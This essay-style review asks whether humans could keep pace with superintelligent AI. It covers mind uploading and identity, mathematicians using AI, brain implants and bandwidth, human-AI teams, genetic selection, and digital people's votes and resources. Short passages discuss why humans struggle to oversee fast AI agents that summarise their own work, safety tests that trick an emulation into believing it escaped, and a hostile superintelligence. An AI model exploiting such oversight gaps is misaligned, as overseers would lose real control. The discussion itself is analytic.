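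*Downloading Hauskeller* illustrates how gradual change can still produce a different thing. Someone covers a man's portrait, one line of pixels at a time, with a portrait of his identical evil twin. Nobody can tell when it stops being a picture of the man, but by the end it is a picture of the twin. In this example, though, the second portrait is of somebody else from the start, while the dispute is over whether Dave's artificial brain belongs to somebody else.

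If Weber is right, the uploading methods that researchers are developing would kill the people who used them, because these methods all slice up a dead brain. For gradual uploading, Chalmers imagines tiny robots that each attach to a neuron, learn how it behaves and take its place. Nobody knows how to build such robots, so people who want to be sure of surviving might do better to wait until superintelligent AI can develop the technology.

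### Deciding under uncertainty

A person might have to decide whether to upload while philosophers still disagree. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) sets this dispute aside and argues mainly from the premise that uploading will always carry some risk of failure. He concludes that a prudent person should refuse. *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) calls this "Searle's Wager", after the philosopher John Searle, who denied that emulating a brain is enough to produce a mind. The wager's crucial premise is that refusing has the higher expected value.

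Whether uploading is worth the risk depends on the alternative. Suppose someone cares only about how long they live and expects 1,000 years of life as an upload if the procedure works. If they would otherwise live another 50 years, uploading is the better bet as long as their chance of surviving it is more than 5 per cent. If medicine could keep their body healthy for 900 years, the chance would have to be more than 90 per cent. A patient with a month to live would lose very little if the procedure failed. Superintelligent AI would probably improve both medicine and uploading, so healthy people might have less reason to take the risk once it existed.

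Philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive by being duplicated. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed. One question concerned a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of those who answered, 35 per cent considered this survival and 40 per cent considered it death. Uploading should be harder to accept as survival for anyone who thinks that a person is a living organism, because an upload would not have a biological brain.

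The answers depend heavily on what people think a person is. In the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, 67 per cent of philosophers who based identity on psychology expected to survive the teletransporter, but only 12 per cent of those who based it on biology did. In 2020, 44 per cent favoured the psychological view and 19 per cent the biological one.

People who work on preserving bodies and brains are more optimistic. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 of them whether an ideal emulation would really revive them. Sixteen answered or leaned yes, five answered or leaned no, and one was unsure. The group is small and has an obvious interest in the answer. In another survey, only about half of people interested in freezing their bodies for later revival felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

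The first uploads might not settle whether people survive uploading. Chalmers expects most people to accept uploading once they see friends go through it and behave normally. But one of McKenzie's respondents pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic. Dave's emulation, DigiDave, would say he was Dave whether or not Dave had survived.

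### Changing a mind enough to match AI

The arguments about Dave assume that his new brain does exactly what the old one did. With such a brain he would remain Dave, but he would not keep pace with AI. To become superintelligent, he needs parts that work differently, and each improvement gives him less in common with the man he was. If he changes everything, the result might be a new AI with Dave's name and childhood memories. This could happen even if Dave never rented faculties from others, which Bostrom's uploads do.

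The best reply is that people already survive enormous changes as they grow up. A physicist of forty remembers almost nothing of being four, and has different tastes, friends and abilities, but nobody thinks the child has died. Each year she remembered much of the year before and kept most of her plans. Chalmers thinks enhancement could work the same way. If engineers overhaul a mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage, he finds it reasonable to say that the person survives.

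The comparison with growing up is persuasive for moderate changes, but growing up mostly ends in adulthood, while the changes needed to keep pace with AI would never end. Suppose a mind keeps 95 per cent of its remaining original memories, values and habits each year. About half are left after 14 years and less than 1 per cent after a century, so the mind ends up with almost nothing in common with the original, even though it changes little in any one year. The same might happen to a biological person who lived for a thousand years, but it would happen much sooner to someone trying to match AI.

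Gradual change also takes time. If an overhaul had to last twenty subjective years to feel like growing up, an upload running at five times normal speed would need four calendar years. AI that doubled its abilities every year would improve sixteenfold in that time. At a hundred times normal speed, the overhaul would take about ten weeks. Fast hardware could ease the conflict between staying the same person and keeping up with AI, but early uploads would probably not have such hardware.

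Another difference is who controls the changes. Parents and teachers influence a child, but they cannot write values into the child's brain. If an AI designed each of Dave's improvements, it could decide what sort of mind he ended up with. It might also give everyone the same design if one worked best. People could try to protect what they cared about most by increasing their memory and speed while leaving their affections and moral views alone. But Shulman's experiments on copies suggest that it may be hard to improve ability without disturbing values.

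There may be no fact that settles whether the enhanced Dave is still Dave. In his reply, Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that there are only connections between earlier and later selves, and that people care about some of these connections more than others. If people came to care about their future uploads as they now care about their future biological selves, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival. Dave would then have to decide whether he wanted to become the enhanced mind. Few four-year-olds would choose to become tax lawyers, though, so what he wants now could mislead him.

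### Whether it would be human extinction

Chalmers treats integration as an alternative to extinction, but Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that it would itself lead to extinction. Uploads would have no biological bodies, would not age and could share memories with one another. Torres considers them so different from people that they would form a new species, "digital posthumans", and argues that humanity would be gone if they replaced biological people. Torres welcomes technology that improves human life, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, but objects to technology meant to replace it.

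Torres also doubts that everyone would have the choice. Somebody would own the computers that uploads ran on, and Torres expects rich technology executives to keep them for themselves, while everyone else loses their jobs and influence to AI and becomes disposable. This objection concerns who would control the transition, so it would be just as serious if uploading preserved identity perfectly.

How bad a voluntary transition would be depends on whether people survive uploading. If everyone chose gradual replacement and survived it, the human species would end without anybody dying, though some people would still regret the loss of bodies, births and ordinary human lives. If uploading kills, the same choices would kill everyone, and the uploads would still report that they had survived. Keeping some people biological would guard against that mistake, but they would then face Chalmers's other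 options, isolation or inferiority.

### Uploading after superintelligence

Some AI industry leaders have spoken of merging with AI as a way to survive it. Torres quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humans could be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. According to Torres, Altman has also signed up with the brain-preservation company Nectome, hoping to be uploaded after death. But in May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" and did not want to replace them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has warned that people who refuse to upgrade will not be around for long to influence the debate.

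If AI comes first, merging offers little protection against it, because a hostile superintelligence would have no reason to help people upload, and one that cared about people would not harm those who stayed as they were. Merging could matter more as protection against other people, since those who controlled AI could enhance themselves and leave everyone else behind.

Chalmers would happily choose gradual uploading over life in an "increasingly slow biological embodiment", but he may not live long enough to have that choice. He therefore considers how a superintelligence might bring back the dead, either by scanning a preserved brain or by trying to reconstruct a person from medical data, videos, writings and the memories of friends. He thinks a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct much of a person from limited records, because human brains have so much structure in common. But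 many different minds could have written the same letters, so a reconstruction from letters alone would probably be what Zanichelli and colleagues call a simulation. A future civilisation might also not want to bring everyone back. Chalmers says he writes about AI and uploading partly to encourage his successors to reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

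## Living people with AI tools and brain implants

Chalmers expects people to fall behind AI as long as any of their thinking depends on neurons. Most people would probably prefer to keep their brains anyway, and AI tools, implants or genetic changes might narrow the gap. Mathematicians are the best example so far, because in 2026 AI began to outdo them at their hardest problems while many were using it in their work.

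### Mathematicians who work with AI

In April 2026, 4 per cent of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI. By August the share was 25 per cent, as Abrishami found in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. By late November it was about half, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*. Much of this use may be minor, since only 6 per cent of preprints in August credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The true shares could be higher, because these figures include only the use that authors disclose.

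AI lets these mathematicians produce results they could not have produced alone, but many of them doubt that this is the purpose of mathematics. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then explained and simplified until a textbook could teach them to students. AI can produce a solution without new ideas or explanations, and the signatories fear that a large number of bare true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

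People also learn from trying to solve a problem, even if they fail. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes when he was about 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61 and so on) and then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), which go up by six each time. He never proved the theorem, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. A child who asked an AI for the proof would miss the practice that led to this understanding.

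Gowers, a Fields medallist himself, did not sign because he thinks many good mathematicians care more about solving problems than about understanding. These mathematicians have lost more to AI, since it now does what they most wanted to do. Gowers's group in Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them, but language models now prove theorems without the group's insights.

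*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that usefulness and understanding are inseparable. People can use a theorem without following its proof, but somebody has to work out which question to ask, and people who lack the relevant understanding cannot tell what they need to know. For example, an engineer might ask an AI whether a bridge can carry a certain weight without knowing that wind can also shake a bridge apart. The AI could point this out, and the engineer would then get a safe bridge, but would depend on the AI to decide what mattered as well as to do the calculations.

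Many people can share the work of understanding a proof. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that some human arguments, such as the classification of finite simple groups, already run to thousands of pages and exceed what any individual can fully absorb. He thinks it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces. That community would also have to keep up with AI. If it came to understand one major proof a year while AI produced ten, 90 would be waiting after a decade.

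AI might also help people digest mathematical results. Students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) planned a contest in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours. About two thousand mathematicians signed a letter against it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the organisers and some of their critics then agreed that the teams should look for new proofs of old results instead. One candidate is a theorem whose 1963 proof fills a journal issue of more than 250 pages. The teams would still have 40 hours, but some would then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors.

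People may also stop learning the skills they would need to follow AI's work. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, thinks fewer economists might internalise their field's ways of thinking once AI gives the right answer on demand. Cowen finds this disturbing but expects AI to benefit economics enormously. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) for preserving the human ability to understand mathematics, but not for keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

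### Merging with AI through an implant

Some technology leaders want a closer connection to AI than a screen and keyboard can provide. Elon Musk hopes to achieve "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" through his company Neuralink so that people are not "left behind" (Alexander Thomas, *Tech is on the cusp of accelerating human evolution*, TechCentral, 2024). Musk thinks speech and writing are too slow to convey what goes on in the mind. He calls this the "bandwidth problem", according to a Scientific American review quoted in *The unbearable slowness of being* (Bownds, 2025). *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce, 2020) describes Ray Kurzweil's version, in which implants fuse human minds with AI and people start to upload themselves around the middle of the century. Sam Altman wrote about merging with AI in 2017 and has since co-founded Merge Labs to work on it.

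So far, brain implants have mainly helped people who cannot move or speak. Electrodes pick up the firing of neurons, often in areas that control movement, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements or sounds. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads that a robot inserts into the brain. In 2024 its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second by the company's measure, compared with about 10 for Neuralink's engineers using a mouse. By January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials. Its rival Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh with 16 electrodes through a blood vessel. With so few electrodes, its patients can make only simple choices, such as when to click.

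Implants that decode speech are faster. Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, reported 62 words per minute from a woman who could no longer speak clearly. In the same year, Metzger and colleagues reached 78 words per minute with 253 electrodes on the surface of another patient's brain. Both systems got about one word in four wrong. In 2024 Card and colleagues cut the errors to less than 3 per cent with 256 electrodes, but their patient conversed at about 32 words per minute. These implants can transform a patient's life, but ordinary conversation runs at around 150 words per minute, so a healthy person would still communicate faster by talking.

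Merge Labs wants to reach far more neurons without pushing electrodes into the brain. The company launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and other investors. It plans to use molecules that interact with neurons and send and receive signals through tissue with methods such as ultrasound. If this worked, healthy people might accept it more readily than brain surgery.

### Ten bits a second

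Musk's plan assumes that the brain has much more to send than speech and typing can convey. Zheng and Meister (2024) cast doubt on this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculating that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the rate can be thought of as the number of binary (yes-or-no) decisions a person makes in a second. Ten such decisions are enough to pick one option out of 1,024.

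Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* describes how Zheng and Meister, who did no new experiments, drew on about a century of published studies of different tasks. For example, a fast typist writes 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one of them takes about 65 bits. Someone who memorises the arrangement in six seconds takes in about 11 bits per second. These calculations count only differences that affect the result, so hitting the keys harder adds no bits.

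The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) explains that each of an eye's 6 million cone cells sends about 270 bits per second, which adds up to about 1.6 billion bits per second per eye. The brain therefore reduces its input about a hundred-million-fold before the person acts on it.

Critics question how widely the figure applies. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but he notes that unconscious processes, such as those used in walking, could run at much higher rates. Those higher rates matter less for keeping pace with AI, because people direct research through conscious choices. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle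 interprets the same evidence as showing a limit below 50 bits per second. Angle's company, Paradromics, makes implants and so would benefit from a higher figure, but even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with the roughly 8 million that a high-quality video stream uses.

A more serious objection is that all the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies. The mind might produce plans and ideas much faster than the body can express them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, leaves this question open but suspects that more bandwidth would soon bring diminishing returns. Turning one face of a Rubik's Cube takes finely coordinated muscles and constant correction by touch and sight, but it carries out only one choice. An implant could make the turn easier without helping the person choose the next one any sooner.

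Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a future Neuralink might be about as fast as talking on the phone. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* reports that the brain would probably communicate through an implant at the same 10 bits per second. Speech implants in 2023 reached 78 words per minute, which is 6.5 bits per second by the measure used for typists and already fairly close to that limit.

Reading more neurons also raises the problem of telling which signals the person means to send. A word can become active in the brain because someone is about to say it, is reading it, or has just decided not to say it. Jiang argues that the person has to select and confirm a message before it counts as theirs, and this takes conscious decisions of the kind that seem to be slow. AI could speed up the process by predicting the rest of a sentence from the first few words, but it would then be writing more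 of the message.

Even a perfect link between brain and computer would save only the time people spend communicating. Suppose a researcher spends one hour in every ten typing instructions and the other nine thinking about what to ask and what the answers mean. An implant that made typing instantaneous would save her that one hour, so she would get about 11 per cent more done.

An implant that wrote knowledge into the brain could do more, because it might shorten the thinking as well. Jiang doubts that it could install physical skills such as playing the piano. A pattern copied from one pianist's brain would not fit another person's hands, muscles and hearing without practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could install facts. Facts would be more useful to a mathematician than physical skills, but they are no longer what mathematicians most lack, since AI can already look them up.

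### When AI improves and the brain does not

Augmentation also leaves the brain doing a shrinking share of the work, because the AI improves every year while the brain stays roughly the same. No implant can solve this problem. If a person and their AI tools each contribute one unit of work a year at first, and the AI's contribution doubles annually, then after five years the AI contributes 32 units and the brain one, or 3 per cent of the total. After ten years the brain's share is less than 0.1 per cent. Their combined output keeps pace with AI, but it would barely fall without the person.

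The person matters more if some step needs a human, but by Amdahl's law that step then limits the speed of the whole project. Suppose that half of a ten-hour project is human work and AI becomes a hundred times faster at the other half. The project still takes just over five hours. A rival whose AI could also do the human half a hundred times faster, and equally well, would finish in six minutes, so an augmented human can be essential to their own project and still lose to a rival who uses no human labour.

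People also have trouble supervising an AI that works so much faster than they do. Suppose an AI agent writes 300 characters per second. By Zheng and Meister's count, that is 300 bits per second, thirty times what a person takes in. Someone supervising 100 such agents could follow about one three-thousandth of their output and would have to rely on summaries, most of which the agents would also write.

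Scientists still supervise AI some of the time. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for greater expertise. They usually supplied their own idea when developing a specific research question, but often asked the AI what to investigate when looking for a direction. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, and the messages would not show whether a scientist had checked an answer in the laboratory. Even so, AI already has some influence over which questions scientists ask, as well as over the answers.

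### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments can test directly whether a person still adds anything by comparing a person working with AI to the same AI working alone. Comparing the team to an unaided person is not enough, because any improvement may come only from the AI.

For a time, chess programs played better with a human partner. Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, described in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) how two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament in 2005 against opponents who included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions their programs should examine more deeply. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

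Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found a similar pattern in 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, working together tended to help. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower the score. In a test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent.

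A team does best when the person knows when to trust the AI. Someone who is good at the task can often recognise the AI's mistakes, but a less skilled person will overrule many correct answers. The experiments mostly used models much weaker than today's, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, a human partner now lowers the team's score more often than in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results for creative tasks such as writing, where people and AI can do different parts of the work, than for decisions.

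Medical trials show why doctors using AI should be compared with AI alone as well as with unaided doctors. *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which an AI second opinion raised the diagnostic accuracy of 70 clinicians from 75 to 82 per cent. This benefits patients, but a comparison with unaided doctors cannot show whether the AI would have done better alone. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors GPT-4 to help with written cases. These doctors scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent. Real patients are harder than written cases because somebody has to examine them and find out what is wrong before a case can be written.

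Bjerre argues that how much of the thinking a person does matters less than whether they can still understand, evaluate and redirect the work and answer for it. On this view, a doctor who uses AI but remains responsible has not been replaced. This is a sensible standard for now, but it becomes harder to meet as AI improves. A hospital might require a doctor to sign every diagnosis long after doctors could no longer tell when the AI was wrong. AI would then be making most of the decisions in practice, even though people appeared to make them all.

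### Improving the brain itself

Genetic enhancement would avoid the problem of the unchanging brain by improving the brain itself. Parents who use IVF could have several embryos tested and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in a 2014 paper that the best of ten embryos would have an IQ about 11.5 points above the average of the ten, and the best of a hundred about 19 points above average. They assumed genetic tests that predict intelligence much better than current ones. They modelled predicted scores as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5.

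Such a gain would be large for a single generation but small compared with AI's progress, and it would arrive late. A child born in 2027 would begin independent research around 2052, twelve years after Erdil's median date for full automation, and Erdil is one of the more cautious forecasters. Laboratories might shorten the cycle by growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells and selecting among several generations of embryos before any child was born. The gains could then be much larger, but the child would still need more than twenty years to grow up, and AI that doubled its abilities every year would improve about a millionfold in twenty years.

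David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, argues that biological minds could still matter because a complete superintelligence would have to master subjective experience as well as formal reasoning. He calls this combination "Turing plus Shulgin", after the computing pioneer Alan Turing and the chemist Alexander Shulgin, who invented and tested psychedelic drugs. Pearce's main premise is that ordinary digital computers can never have unified conscious minds. If so, AI could not understand experience from the inside, and uploading people would not solve the problem, so a complete superintelligence would require improved biological brains. In one parable, he imagines people who repeatedly edit their own genes, become far more intelligent and spread through the galaxy.

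Even if Pearce is right about consciousness, biological people might not keep pace with AI, because an AI does not need experiences to prove a theorem or run a company. Pearce could fairly deny that such an AI was fully intelligent, but it would still outcompete people for work.

Enhancing living adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Drugs can already make people more alert, and future gene therapies might do more. But an adult brain has finished most of its development, so altering its genes may achieve less than altering an embryo's. Doctors would also have to watch the first patients for years to learn whether a treatment harmed their memory or personality. Thomas adds that enhancement would probably make an already unequal world much more unequal. If only the rich could afford a useful treatment, most people would fall behind the rich as well as behind AI.

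## Karnofsky's digital people and the division of space, votes and wealth

People who cannot match AI in ability might still own a large share of future resources, or have a say in how they are governed. Their share would depend less on ability than on who claims resources first and whom the law counts as a person.

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he explains how "humans as we know them" might stop being the main force in the world. Digital people could copy themselves and think fast, so their population and economy would grow very quickly. They could live wherever computers run, and the societies they founded could last almost indefinitely.

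### Copying and explosive growth

Karnofsky's argument about growth comes from an earlier essay in the series, *The Duplicator*, in which he imagines a machine that makes instant copies of people. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who co-invented the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could pursue every experiment she has no time for, and other copies could take up physics or computer science.

A larger gain would come from a feedback loop. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output can support more people, who have more ideas. On this view, the loop made growth accelerate for thousands of years and then stopped working because richer parents began to have fewer children. Extra output now makes people richer instead of more numerous. Copying would restore the loop, since anyone who could pay for a copy would get a trained adult at once.

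In Karnofsky's example, 100 people start by producing 100 units of goods a year. Every 10 units are enough to make one new copy of a person, and 100 people have enough ideas in a year to make everyone 5 per cent more productive. Without copying, output grows by 5 per cent every year. With copying, it grows by 15.5 per cent in the first year, because there are 10 per cent more people and each produces 5 per cent more. If each person keeps having ideas at the same rate, growth reaches 38 per cent in the tenth year and 146 per cent in the fifteenth.

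Ideas may get harder to find, and growth would then accelerate only if the population grew faster than the difficulty did. Economic history also may not fit the pattern. If it does fit, Karnofsky thinks the economy could double every year or even every month until it hit physical limits. Caplan's objection to Hanson's monthly doubling, that real growth runs into hundreds of bottlenecks, applies here too.

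A population that doubled every year would soon overtake a much larger one that grew slowly. Yearly doubling multiplies a population about a billionfold in 30 years (2^30 is about 1.07 billion), while growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies it 1.8-fold (1.02^30 is about 1.81). If a thousand emulations began doubling every year alongside ten billion biological people growing at 2 per cent, the emulations would outnumber them after 24 years. Starting with a million emulations would bring that date forward by only about ten years.

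### How much room there is in space

Bostrom points out that a population could not keep doubling every year for long, even if it settled space at the speed of light. If the rate at which settlers reach new resources grows with the square of time, the total grows with the cube, like the volume of a sphere whose radius grows by a light-year every year.

The percentage growth therefore keeps falling. If resources are spread evenly, the sphere grows by 33 per cent between years 10 and 11, by 3 per cent between years 100 and 101, and by 0.3 per cent between years 1,000 and 1,001. After the fourth year it never doubles within a year, so the population can't either, unless people live on fewer resources. Real resources come in clumps, with a gap of four light-years between the Sun and the nearest star. Growth would therefore be less smooth, but it would face the same limit in the long run.

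Once a population reaches that limit, faster copying no longer helps it grow. A group that could double every week and one that could double every decade would each fill the space it owned and then stop growing, so in the long run the rules of ownership would matter more than birth rates.

An early start could decide who owns which parts of space. If two groups leave Earth a year apart and travel at the same speed, the later group arrives everywhere a year after the first. Under a rule of first come, first served, it might get nothing. Better engines could make up for the delay, since a ship that leaves a year later but travels 1 per cent faster overtakes the first after 100 years. But ships already travelling close to the speed of light could hardly go any faster, so latecomers would never catch up.

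### Who might claim it

Somebody might win this race before anyone leaves the solar system. The online essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever first starts building a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, would have a good chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. One reader thought this was probably 10 to 35 years away.

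Another reader doubted that space would make much difference, because growth on Earth alone might be enough for one party to keep increasing its share of resources. This could happen if growth speeds up with size and a party that starts with more than half of the world's resources refuses to trade. Suppose two parties hold 60 and 40 units, and each grows every decade by a percentage equal to the number of units it held at the start of that decade. Over three decades, the larger party's share rises from 60 per cent to 63, then 68, then 77. Trade would weaken the effect, because the smaller party could use some of the larger one's ideas.

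Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also think a race to outgrow rivals is more likely than an immediate war. Once one side was overwhelmingly stronger, it could easily coerce the others. They add that even within the solar system, most future resources lie beyond Earth, so today's borders and property titles are no guide to who should have them.

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) calls space one of the few commons that international law still protects, and warns that rich countries and companies want to privatise it. Stanford University also reports evidence that the treaty's norms are eroding. At least fifty countries have signed the Artemis Accords, which set out principles for using the Moon's resources, but Russia and China have not.

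Bostrom and Shulman would add rules to the treaty and suggest some minimum shares for people. They think everyone should get at least a quadrillionth of all the resources that humanity can reach. They see a weaker case for giving existing humanity as a whole about a tenth. For ten billion people, the quadrillionths add up to only 0.001 per cent of the total, while a tenth would give each person 10,000 times as much. Even a quadrillionth would be 1,000 stars if settlers could eventually reach 10^18 stars.

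### What digitised humans have that AI lacks

Purpose-built AI has every advantage that Karnofsky finds in digital people, including the ability to settle space and preserve its institutions. Karnofsky also expects that advanced AI could restart the loop between ideas and population. His argument is a good reason to expect software to outnumber biological people, but no reason to expect much of that software to be human.

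Arriving late would make this worse for uploads. If AI and uploads both doubled every year from the same starting number, but uploads began ten years later, there would be 1,024 AIs for every upload from then on. If AI or its owners had already claimed everything within reach, uploads could multiply only on computers that others let them use.

Digitised humans would therefore need a claim that did not depend on being more useful than AI. An upload could keep its original's land and shares if the law treated the two as the same person. Whoever controlled the AI might also care about uploads, or hope to become one. Uploads would also have a strong moral argument. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came to exist. A good emulation is the clearest case, because it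 works just as a human mind does.

Moral arguments could also favour AI over uploads. Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to be able to create "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. If the energy one biological person needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a government that wanted to do the most good could get 120 months of digital life from that energy instead of one month of biological life. But it might do even more good by running minds designed for happiness, because uploads would have only the capacity for pleasure that evolution gave humans. Uploads could redesign themselves to compete, but like Chalmers's enhanced Dave, they might not remain the same people.

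*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticises Shulman and Bostrom for confusing one mind with an unusually strong claim with many minds whose ordinary claims add up. The distinction is useful here because each upload would have only an ordinary human claim. A limit on copying would keep the uploads' total claims modest, but it would not reduce the claim of a single AI that could gain more than all of humanity combined.

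Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. If total wealth grew a millionfold, the human share would be worth 100 times everything people own today. Someone who cared only about total well-being would give up one part in 10,000, and ordinary people might find the result at least 90 per cent as good as having everything. The deal would have to specify whether uploads counted as humans. If they did, and could copy themselves freely, they might soon use up the human share.

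### One vote for every copy

If every upload had a vote, elections would be easy to buy. Suppose a country has ten million voters, evenly divided, and an upload costs $10,000 a year to run, or about $27 a day. For $27 million, a candidate could run a million copies of one loyal supporter on polling day. If copies had to exist for a year before they could vote, the price would rise to $10 billion, but fall as computers got cheaper. The winners could then rewrite the laws on tax and property.

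Shulman and Bostrom look for fair rules by asking what people would accept if they could multiply as easily as uploads. If anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit births, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. Governments might issue a fixed number of permits, or require would-be parents to set aside enough money to support the child. If people could duplicate themselves, the constitution might require them to share their vote with their duplicates. Similar rules for uploads would therefore not be discrimination.

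If copies share a vote, nobody gains political power by making them, but this becomes less fair as the copies grow apart. Two copies who had lived separately for fifty years might disagree about everything and still have half a vote each, while identical twins have one each. A country could give each copy a full vote after twenty years, but it would have to count calendar years, because an upload running a thousand times faster than normal would experience twenty years in about a week.

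In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether exact copies should count separately, for example whether a computer that runs an identical happy life a million times creates a million times as much value as one that runs it once. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs contain twice as much experience as one. The answer has little bearing on votes, because Kent's imagined lives take place in sealed, identical worlds, whereas copies who worked and voted would have different experiences from the first day.

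Sharing a vote does not work for minds that are not copies of a voter. In *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky imagines couples who have children by combining their minds. If each child eventually got a full vote, one couple could produce thousands of voters. A company could also train a million slightly different AIs. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Such regulation would mean monitoring privately owned computers, which many people would resist.

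*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that this whole approach is too conservative, and resembles an attempt to update the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world in which its basic concepts no longer apply. Merged minds, for instance, might have no clear number of votes. This criticism may be right about the distant future, but the first uploads would still be recognisable individuals, and the rules for them would affect who had the power to write later rules.

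### Whether an emulation would have rights

An upload can vote or own anything only if the law treats it as a person. In an optimistic story by Karnofsky, regulators secure this legal status before the first upload exists. A company owns the computers but not the people on them. Each upload starts with some money and a prepaid contract to keep it running until at least 100 years after the birth of the person it was copied from, and the company may not significantly change an upload's surroundings without the upload's consent. Without such rules, anyone who owned a server could force copies of people to work or use them in experiments.

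Copies in this story also need a guarantee of a reasonably long life. If the guarantee had to cover fifty years of hardware at $10,000 a year, each copy would cost $500,000 in advance, which would slow copying a great deal. At $1 a year, the guarantee would cost $50 and hardly slow copying at all.

Developers might have strong reasons to deny emulations these rights. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To find out whether she is safe, the engineers trick her into thinking she has escaped and watch what she does. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and try again, and they delete many versions of her in the process. The finished Emma works without pay and cannot vote, own property or sign a contract.

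Emma's mind is at least as capable as a human adult's, and most people would consider it gravely wrong to treat an adult this way. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs, including deception, confinement and brainwashing. But the company has a good reason for its tests, because releasing an untested Emma might endanger everyone. Bradley and Saad think the problem may be solvable, but they recommend delaying such systems until someone has solved it.

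The company might reply that it can make up for the harm by giving Emma plenty of pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer that good deeds do not usually cancel injuries. Someone who punches a colleague cannot justify it by pointing out that they once supported her pay rise. Pleasure for the finished Emma also does nothing for the versions the company deleted. The company might add that a less careful rival would otherwise create her first. That could well be true, but it supports a law that binds every company more than it supports letting each company decide.

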